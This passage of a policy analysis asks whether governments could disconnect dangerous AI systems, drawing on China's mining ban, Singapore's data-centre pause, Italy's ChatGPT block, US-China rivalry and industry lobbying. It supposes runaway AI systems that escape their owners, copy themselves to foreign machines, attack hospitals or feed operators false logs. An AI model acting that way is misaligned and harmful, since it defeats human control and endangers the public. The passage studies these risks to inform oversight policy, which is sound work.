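| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

After China shut down a large part of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2021, the global total took only about six months to recover almost fully. Total computing power reached its lowest point on June 27, had nearly returned to its earlier level by December 21, and set a new record in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

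China's reported share of mining jumped from zero in August to 22.3% in September, too fast for miners to have found or built that many hidden sites. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many of them probably never stopped, and routed their connections through foreign servers until they felt safe. The August figure is therefore probably too low. The 38% drop in the network's total computing power is better evidence that many machines were switched off, because analysts can estimate that total without knowing where the miners are.

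Underground mining has continued in China. Philpot (2026) reports in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* that the country still had 12.2% of the world's mining power in the third quarter of 2026, behind only the United States and Russia. Philpot works for Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, and his figures aren't directly comparable with Cambridge's. But if they are even roughly right, a state as powerful as China has failed to close this industry completely in five years.

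AI would be harder to move or hide on this scale. Covert miners used small, scattered sites, some with off-grid electricity. A large training run would not fit in them, but a small AI system could be hidden much as the miners' machines were. Mining sites could also speed up migration, since they already have power. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing.

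The ban is weak evidence about whether China would close AI facilities. It showed that China could cut off an industry's electricity, but China's economic planning agency said in a notice that September that mining used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice barred power companies from supplying miners and made the ban on new projects part of how the state judged officials' performance in saving energy. It also told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data.

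Even though miners moved abroad, the ban could still meet Beijing's aim of saving energy at home, because a machine that moved to Texas no longer used Chinese electricity. Whether it met the other aim, cutting carbon emissions, depended on where the miners went. Cambridge cites research suggesting that the ban made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. In the two-country example, this would mean that acting alone increased the total harm.

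### Singapore's overflow

Singapore is a closer comparison because it paused new data centers, the kind of building that runs AI. Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020, the year after the pause began. By 2024 it had about 397 MW, roughly 80% of Malaysia's total. AMRO says that Singapore's pause "helped boost" investment in Johor, but also credits cheap electricity, plentiful water and Malaysia's appeal to both American and Chinese companies.

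Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) puts the investment Johor drew after the pause at $35 billion. Without the pause, not all of that would have gone to Singapore. Some capacity figures are also too high for this comparison. Fortune (2025) gives Johor more than 1,500 MW for 2024, nearly four times AMRO's number, probably because it includes unfinished projects.

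Most of Johor's growth came after Singapore ended its pause on new data centres in January 2022. Developers needed years to build, and Singapore still rations new capacity. Companies asked for far more than the 200 MW it provisionally awarded in its latest round, and Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to move to Johor.

Singapore never told a running data center to stop, so no company had to move its existing work. The Johor case shows that companies will invest across the border when a government blocks new projects, but it doesn't show how quickly they could replace a facility they had just lost.

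Singapore also had much less to fear from going first than a government facing a dangerous AI system would. It was worried about land, power and water, so migration partly solved its problem, because data centers in Johor use Malaysia's. Its companies could still use computers a short distance away. But if a government feared that an AI system would attack hospitals over the internet, moving the system to Johor wouldn't help, because it could attack just as well from there.

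The places the work moves to may soon restrict it too. Within about a year of the Chinese ban, Kazakhstan raised taxes on cryptocurrency miners and began a crackdown on unregistered ones after electricity shortages. Malaysia's first protests against a data center complex took place in Johor, which has banned the two most water-intensive categories of data center, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Operators of Johor's 19 working data centers requested 73 million liters of water a day and got approval for 21 million, The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* reports.

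Limits on data centers would not necessarily keep AI out. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in early 2026 that the federal government had been rejecting data centers unrelated to AI for about two years, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*. A country short of power may reserve it for AI work that another government wants to stop.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

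Italy restricted an AI product before its neighbors did. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its privacy concerns (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*).

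The two economists used the block to measure how much programmers depended on the chatbot. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared Italians with people in Austria, France and Spain. They looked at four working days before the block and four after it.

The block had no significant effect on Italian programmers' overall output. They closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and other project tasks. But less experienced users, meaning those with newer accounts, were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been distracting them or giving them faulty code that took time to fix.

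The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, had first reported a large loss. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) studied just over 8,000 professional users and estimated that Italians' output fell by about half for two working days before recovering. The 2024 paper replaces it and is the better guide. A minister who read only the 2023 paper, within weeks of the block, would have greatly overestimated the loss.

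Even the later result may be a poor guide to the effects of a block today. Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant, and searches for software that disguises a user's location jumped after the block. Programmers also rely on AI much more now than they did in early 2023. A longer block, or one that covered several companies' models, would probably do more damage.

Italy's case suggests that a country can influence a company without hosting its computers. OpenAI could run ChatGPT from almost anywhere, but its Italian customers would still be in Italy. The authority was also enforcing the GDPR, so OpenAI had reason to worry that regulators elsewhere in the EU would follow.

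A host government could use the same kind of influence to discourage companies from moving their work abroad. If it disconnected a facility and also barred its residents from using the service when it was run from another country, the company would gain less by moving, particularly if the host country was a large market. Some people would get around the block, as Italians did. The threat would also be useless against a runaway system that had no paying customers to lose.

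## Does competition with rival states rule out a shutdown at home?

Computing jobs that leave Virginia for Texas, or Singapore for Johor, go somewhere friendly. American officials worry more about China, which they see as a military rival. Many of them argue against holding back the American AI industry because China would use the time to catch up. This is a good argument against a long national halt, but a weak one against switching off a single dangerous system.

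### The race argument

The argument starts from the claim that advanced AI will give a country a large military and economic advantage. A system that can do AI research can also help build its successor, so a small lead now might become a large one. Proponents say China is close behind and would not stop just because the United States did, so a US shutdown would give China the lead. They say a shutdown wouldn't improve safety either, because Chinese developers would soon build something equally dangerous and the United States would have less say over how they used it. This last point makes the argument hard to dismiss, because it should trouble even people who care only about safety.

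The Trump administration has built its AI policy on the race with China. In *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's full title begins with "Winning the Race", and its first part aims to remove red tape that holds back AI, according to Ford (2025) on the legal website Lawfare.

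The administration used the same reasoning against state governments. The White House's executive order of December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". It set up a task force to challenge state laws that hinder this leadership, and it restricts some federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that don't comply, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

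The order also calls for a federal law to override state AI laws. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, that law would not override state rules on AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. New York's pause on new data centers would probably survive, but a state law requiring a kill switch in AI models, like the one California is considering, might not. So the administration would let states refuse new data centers while limiting their power over the AI models that run in them.

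Others apply the race argument to data centers too. The economist Vance Ginn, in the Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* (2026), warns that if local opponents block data centers, the United States will build less of the infrastructure it needs and China will gain the advantage. He doesn't estimate how much capacity would be lost. A company that can't build in Loudoun County, Virginia, would try Ohio or Malaysia long before China.

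Trump has repeated the argument since AI incidents became a public concern. When he met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, but also that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

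Trump was talking about regulation, and a president who dislikes permanent rules might still order an emergency stop. His administration had already put export controls on two Anthropic models that June. Some members of Congress reject the competition argument altogether. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development.

Chinese leaders describe the competition differently in public. Xi said in July that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country", and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Chinese state media and commentators expect American restrictions to push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026).

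None of this shows whether China would keep going if the United States stopped. Xi's proposals were meant for foreign audiences and would also extend China's influence. American officials can reasonably assume, though not know, that China would continue, since a country that is behind has an obvious reason to use the time to catch up. That assumption is more plausible for AI development in general than for a particular system that has started attacking hospitals.

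### What would a stop cost in lead time?

How much of its lead a country would lose in a shutdown depends on how long the shutdown lasts and how far ahead the country is. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the American lead were four months, and every American developer stopped for two weeks while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose about 11% of its lead.

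The table shows how the share changes with other leads and longer stops.

| Length of stop | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 11% lost | 6% lost | 4% lost |
| Three months | 75% lost | 38% lost | 25% lost |
| One year | All lost; China eight months ahead | All lost; China four months ahead | All lost; the two are level |

The loss from disconnecting one facility would be much smaller than the national losses above. If a site did 5% of the country's AI work, disconnecting it for two weeks would lose as much work as stopping all AI work in the country for about 17 hours. The loss would be greater if the site were training the country's best new model, which might then arrive two weeks late.

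Even if the government shut down the leading American company, the other American developers would carry on. If the leader was four months ahead of China and the second-best American company was three months ahead, the shutdown would shorten the country's lead by at most one month. That limit would hold however long the shutdown lasted, as long as the second company stayed three months ahead.

A short shutdown could set a company back by more than the time it is offline, because a large training run may take time to restart and customers may leave. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, each week also brings more progress than the one before. But the company would have to spend some of the time fixing the fault anyway.

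A year-long national halt would be far more dangerous for the country that stopped. China might not gain the full 12 months, because catching up with a leader is easier than moving ahead of one. But China would need less hardware as time passed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could build the same system a year later with a third of the computing. A government that wanted to keep its lead could therefore accept a short stop much more easily than an open-ended one.

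### A better model is not a strategic lead

The calculation assumes that what matters is the gap between the two countries' best models, measured as the time one country takes to match the other's results on some set of tests. A strategic lead, the time during which a country can use its better systems to do something its rival can't match or undo, may be much longer or shorter than that gap.

A good model gives a country power only if the country has enough chips to run it widely and its armed forces and companies learn how to use it. If the armed forces took two years to adopt a new model, a two-week delay in building it would add only about 2% to the wait. But a country could lose its lead overnight, even without a shutdown, if a rival stole a copy of the model.

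Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest measuring a country's AI power by its total computing capacity and the number of leading models it has in the newest generation, in the last three generations, and overall. They compare this to air power, where a few of the latest jets are less useful than a large fleet backed by the ability to design and build more. These measures are an untested sketch, but by any of them, a two-week shutdown of one site would barely change a country's position, because it would still have its chips and older models. A long closure could do serious damage if the chips aged and the engineers left.

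Clancy and Naugle also describe how a race could become self-reinforcing. If one country responds to a rival's AI by giving more electricity, water and skilled workers to its own AI, the rival feels threatened and does the same. A government in this cycle might see even a brief shutdown as a loss, regardless of its calculated effect.

The US government doesn't protect every week of its lead over China, however. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has licensed some sales, including of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Those chips could help Chinese developers for years. An administration that accepts this could presumably accept a two-week delay to stop a dangerous system.

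### A system that nobody controls

The race argument assumes that American AI systems serve American interests, but a system that has escaped its owner's control may not. The armed forces can't plan an operation around a model that ignores orders, and a company can't sell work it can't check. If the system is also breaking into the host country's hospitals and utilities, keeping it on would harm the country's own citizens to protect a lead in something the country can't use.

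Real cases would often be less clear. A model might do excellent work for millions of customers and break out of a test once. The fear of helping China would then give officials a reason to wait for another week of investigation. The race argument probably has the most influence in such cases, by making officials demand more proof before they act.

Governments might have a less damaging option than closing the site. If the operator still controlled the building, it could stop the faulty model and run an older one on the same chips. The country would temporarily lose its best model but keep its computing capacity.

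*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, describes six runs of an exercise exploring how rivalry with China affects decisions about AI. Participants had to advise the US president on how to respond to a developing situation. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Next, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

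Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those who thought the danger to humanity mattered less than falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. But participants who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

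People therefore made opposite recommendations in response to the same Chinese program, depending on how dangerous they thought the technology was. This suggests that competition alone doesn't determine what a government will do. But the scenario was about who would reach AGI first, and no AI system in it had escaped control. It also provides little evidence of how Chinese officials would choose.

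### Would a rival stop too?

Rivalry makes it riskier to act alone. In the earlier example of two countries that share 100 units of harm, each would do better to disconnect its facilities if it saw more than a one-in-seven chance that the other would join in. Now suppose a country that acts alone also loses 20 units of strategic advantage to the other.

A country that acts alone would now lose 75 instead of 55, and one that holds back while the other acts would lose 20 instead of 40. If both act, each still loses 10, and if neither does, each still loses 50. Acting therefore makes a country 10 better off if the other also acts and 25 worse off if it doesn't, so acting is worthwhile only if the country is at least 71% sure that the other will act too. If the strategic advantage were worth more than 30 units, each country would hold back even if it were certain that the other would act.

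These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why rivals need to be able to communicate. A government that has to be 71% sure what its rival will do can't rely on a guess. It needs hardly any reassurance for a short stop at one site, where the strategic loss is close to zero.

The United States and China have taken a small step toward cooperating on AI. On September 25, 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments' texts are almost identical.

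Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

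Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to China's official news agency, Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to make sure AI "remains under human control". A verbal agreement about weapons doesn't commit either country to disconnecting anything. Still, both governments have now said publicly that they don't want AI to escape human control, which makes it harder to claim that China would welcome a runaway American system.

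The incident channel could be useful in a shutdown. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. If an American system had copied itself to machines in China, Washington would need Beijing to disconnect those machines, and Beijing would have its own reason to do so.

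Triolo says both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other. He also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A government that reports a runaway system admits that one of its leading companies has lost control, and may also reveal how the system works. When relations are tense, officials might prefer to say nothing. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

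A long halt would require more than a channel for alerts. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants governments to be able to restrain AI. He argues that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires countries to verify each other's compliance. His plan would put large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centers, track the production of new chips and ban training above a set amount of computing. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they are off.

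That last measure would mean disconnection on a huge scale and end the income from running existing AI systems. Military sites would be another difficulty, since few governments would want a rival's inspectors inside them. But waiting is also risky, because Barnett expects restraint to get harder as chips spread and societies come to depend on AI. A government that puts off a halt until its rival agrees could lose the ability to impose one.

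### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has already harmed a leading American AI company on security grounds, despite the competition with China. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude the company's products from its systems. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations failed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

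The Pentagon began removing Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies could still buy it. A federal judge in California ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the company's designation as a supply chain risk, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court found the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work.

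Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

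Seventeen former national security officials have used competition with China as an argument against the Pentagon. They told the appeals court that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI, and pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The administration has defended the designation anyway, and was willing to give up some access to one of the country's best models when it thought security, or its own authority, was at stake.

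This is only modest evidence that the government would disconnect a dangerous system. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic placed too many limits on its AI, which is almost the opposite of fearing that an AI has too few. The former officials also believe that the decision was political and that the security reasons came later. If they're right, the government may ignore the race argument when it is angry with a company, but be less willing to do so when a company it likes has a dangerous system. The government also gave up relatively little by making the designation, since Anthropic's data centers kept running and the Pentagon could presumably buy AI from its competitors.

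The ruling could make a shutdown easier to defend in court. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear as reasonable without requiring proof that Anthropic had acted in bad faith, and judges might defer just as much to officials who disconnected a facility for security reasons. But a government has far more freedom to choose what it buys than to switch off a private company's computers.

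## How much influence do AI and cloud companies have over host governments?

AI and cloud companies have spent record sums on American politics since 2025, and Congress has put few new rules on them. But they have often failed to get the laws they wanted, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that Washington will punish a leading AI company at short notice despite the industry's spending. Most of these companies try hard to avoid such disputes.

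### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American law requires companies to report their quarterly spending on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) adds up the spending reported by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their main trade associations. Together they spent $41 million in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier. Six of the companies paid 324 lobbyists between April and June, or about three for every five members of Congress.

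Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The AI developers spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent more by June 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and both it and OpenAI set new records in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure for 2026 is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the Amazon figure in the table is from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

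| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Third | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Alphabet (Google) | Second | $5.3 million | Issue One |
| Amazon | First | $4.4 million | Axios |
| Microsoft | Second | About $3 million | Issue One |
| Nvidia | Third | $2.15 million | Infobae |
| Anthropic | Third | $2.11 million | Infobae |
| OpenAI | Third | $1.53 million | Infobae |

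The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the two AI developers use the one in the lobbying law. The figures also leave out lobbying by everyone else with an interest in AI. Bloomberg Government estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

The technology industry spends about €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023, according to a 2025 count by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Meta was again the largest spender, at about €10 million. The total combines hundreds of companies' estimates of their own spending, so it doesn't show that the industry prioritizes Brussels over Washington.

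### Pressure on local officials

Companies influence county governments in ways that federal lobbying reports don't cover. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, argues their case to state and county officials, as it did in Loudoun. A trade association can warn of lawsuits or lost tax revenue without any one company having to oppose a popular measure under its own name.

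Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before telling them which company wants to build. They have an ordinary commercial reason, since landowners would raise their prices if they knew a company like Amazon was the buyer. But residents then learn about the project late, and officials can't freely ask outsiders for advice. In the Texas audit, the state received permission to publish the answers for hardly any of the projects.

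The threat of a lawsuit deters small governments more than large ones. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after a developer sued, while the larger Loudoun County, Virginia, went ahead with its pause despite warnings of lawsuits. National governments have less to fear from lawsuits, but they worry, as Ireland did, that companies will invest elsewhere.

Officials also rely on the industry for expertise, as Amsterdam did when it replaced its moratorium. Yau, Haugen and colleagues (2026), who work with a progressive think tank that wants to shrink the industry, go further in *AI First*, arguing that people with investments in AI shape American policy from inside the government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, argued for light federal rules, but many people without AI investments hold the same view.

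Pressure from companies often fails. Yau and colleagues report that local opposition helped block or stall 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025. This is consistent with the finding that moratoria delayed only three projects, because local governments can also refuse rezoning, and developers sometimes give up before a vote.

### The 2026 elections

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, a network of these committees, launched in August 2025 to support candidates who want light federal AI rules instead of separate state laws. It raised $125 million in its first few months, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The biggest named donors were OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife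 Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders. One affiliate supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit arm can run advertisements without disclosing who paid for them.

Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Scripps News later reported, in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), that the network had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

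Meta set up its own committees. One of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to support AI-friendly state candidates, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. So Public First, which wanted stricter rules and had money from an AI developer, outspent Leading the Future, which did not want stricter rules. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy nonprofit, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), which quotes him, notes that some companies favor more oversight.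 But both networks promote AI, so neither had much reason to seek candidates eager to close data centers.

Leading the Future's best-known victory came in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law, and he lost. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the difference in the two groups' spending doesn't explain his loss.

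Leading the Future did better than its opponents in other primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the group spent over $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, who all won or reached a runoff.

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Only 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, and most of those in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost even though the network and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two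 AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Trump had won her state by 18 points in 2024.

The two networks had mostly withdrawn by then. According to an analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the retreat to public hostility toward AI and data centers. Leading the Future has said that money works better in primaries, where it can make a little-known candidate familiar, and both explanations could be true.

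Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centers to help defeat Republican incumbents, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). However, Democrats did well almost everywhere in that election, so both might have won without mentioning data centers.

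Donors may not get the policies they want even when the candidate they back wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who will be Florida's next governor. He then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

### Did the money change decisions?

Companies often spend most on lobbying when they are in trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether the spending works. Anthropic more than quadrupled its first-quarter lobbying spending between 2025 and 2026, during what Fortune (2026) calls a "rocky relationship" with the White House. Anyone who simply compared the company's lobbying with the government's treatment of it would conclude that lobbying made things worse. By contrast, election donors will seem more influential than they are if they back likely winners or politicians who already agree with them.

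Political scientists have generally found less influence than the public might expect. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. They also asked why companies would give so little if contributions reliably bought valuable policies. The same question applies to the AI industry, which spent $41 million on lobbying in half a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent that much on capital investments about every 26 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

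Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak relationship between each side's resources and the outcome. The side defending existing policy usually won.

AI companies' record in Congress fits that finding. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome determined opposition, so the companies need only 41 senators to block a new restriction. But they failed to get Congress to pass a law stopping states from regulating AI.

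Ot.gr's *Οι εταιρείες ξοδεύουν ποσά - ρεκόρ για λόμπινγκ στην Ουάσιγκτον* (2026), a Greek account of a Financial Times report, quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry. She says very little else changed in regulation and the companies had a good quarter overall. She attributes the government's preference for mild guidance over enforceable rules to their lobbying. Trump's opposition to regulation and the Senate's voting rules might have produced the same result without the lobbying.

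State laws are easier to pass. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a kill-switch bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, which Anthropic had endorsed, that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. According to Lau and colleagues, the version that legislators passed would have required safety plans and incident reports and banned the release of "high-risk models". Leading the Future said the bill would slow American progress and help China. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

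In both states, the industry's opponents got a law, but a milder one than they first proposed. The companies' support for these laws is weak evidence that they would accept a shutdown, because publishing a safety plan is a much smaller burden for a developer than turning off its best model.

Barnett lists AI companies' influence among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, but he considers it reversible and thinks society's dependence on AI would be harder to undo. The midterms partly support this view, since voters can replace politicians much faster than a hospital or a bank can replace the software it runs on. But he also thinks company influence would worsen the effects of dependence.

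### An order made within hours

A company has months to fight a bill, so it can hire lobbyists, run advertisements and seek the 41 US Senate votes needed to sustain a filibuster. If officials were deciding within hours whether to disconnect a facility, the company would be helped more by being able to reach them directly and give a convincing account of what was happening.

The export controls of June 2026 are the best available test of an AI company's influence over its host government. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in that quarter, its most up to then. Export controls were one of the main subjects, and its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, Axios reports. The government put controls on two of its models anyway. It lifted them 18 days later. Anthropic's contacts may have helped with that, but lobbying reports, which list subjects and meetings,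 don't show whether they did.

The evidence behind the order came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also develops its own AI models. This shows how much officials may depend on companies to discover a danger, but also that a developer can't always control what the government hears. A rival, customer or independent researcher may report a problem the developer would prefer to handle quietly.

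Officials would depend much more on the operator if nobody else could see what a system was doing. Suppose they have four hours to decide whether to cut the building's power, and the operator tells them that it has isolated the system and that a power cut would take a hospital's records offline. If the officials can't check either claim, waiting will look like the responsible choice, even if the company has never made a political donation. The operator could also be sincere but wrong, like the firm in Colgan and colleagues' example, whose AI system fed it false logs.

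Donations could still affect who gets access to officials. Kalla and Broockman tested this in a 2016 paper, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, telling a random selection of the offices that the attendees were donors and the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. The experiment measured access to Congress, not influence over a decision, but access is what a company would need most in an emergency. The Brockmans gave $50 million in this election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller and colleagues. Donors on that scale can presumably reach the White House more easily than the engineer who first noticed the problem.

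Regular contact with companies could also help officials act. OpenAI said in its third-quarter lobbying report that it had discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models with Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and others, according to Infobae. Officials who have had those discussions would know whom to call and what to ask. But if most of what they know about the risk came from OpenAI, they might share its mistakes.

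The United States tends to deal with AI companies one at a time. Ot.gr reports that Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told the Financial Times that even written policy takes the form of letters to a single company. He sees the lack of consistent rules as a real gap. A company's room to negotiate and its protection therefore depend partly on whether it is on good terms with the administration. Six technology companies did reach a joint voluntary accord with Trump on September 29, which commits them to internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so an official who wanted a system switched off would still have to persuade the company or find a law to use.

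## Could the UAE or Saudi Arabia switch off a campus tied to the United States?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia each have a national champion in AI, a company that the state backs as a strategic asset. A government that disconnected one of its champion's data centers would partly be acting against its own interests. It would also have to consider the US government, which decides whether the two champions can buy the best chips. The US government is separate from the American AI companies, even when they are on good terms.

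### What the governments have agreed

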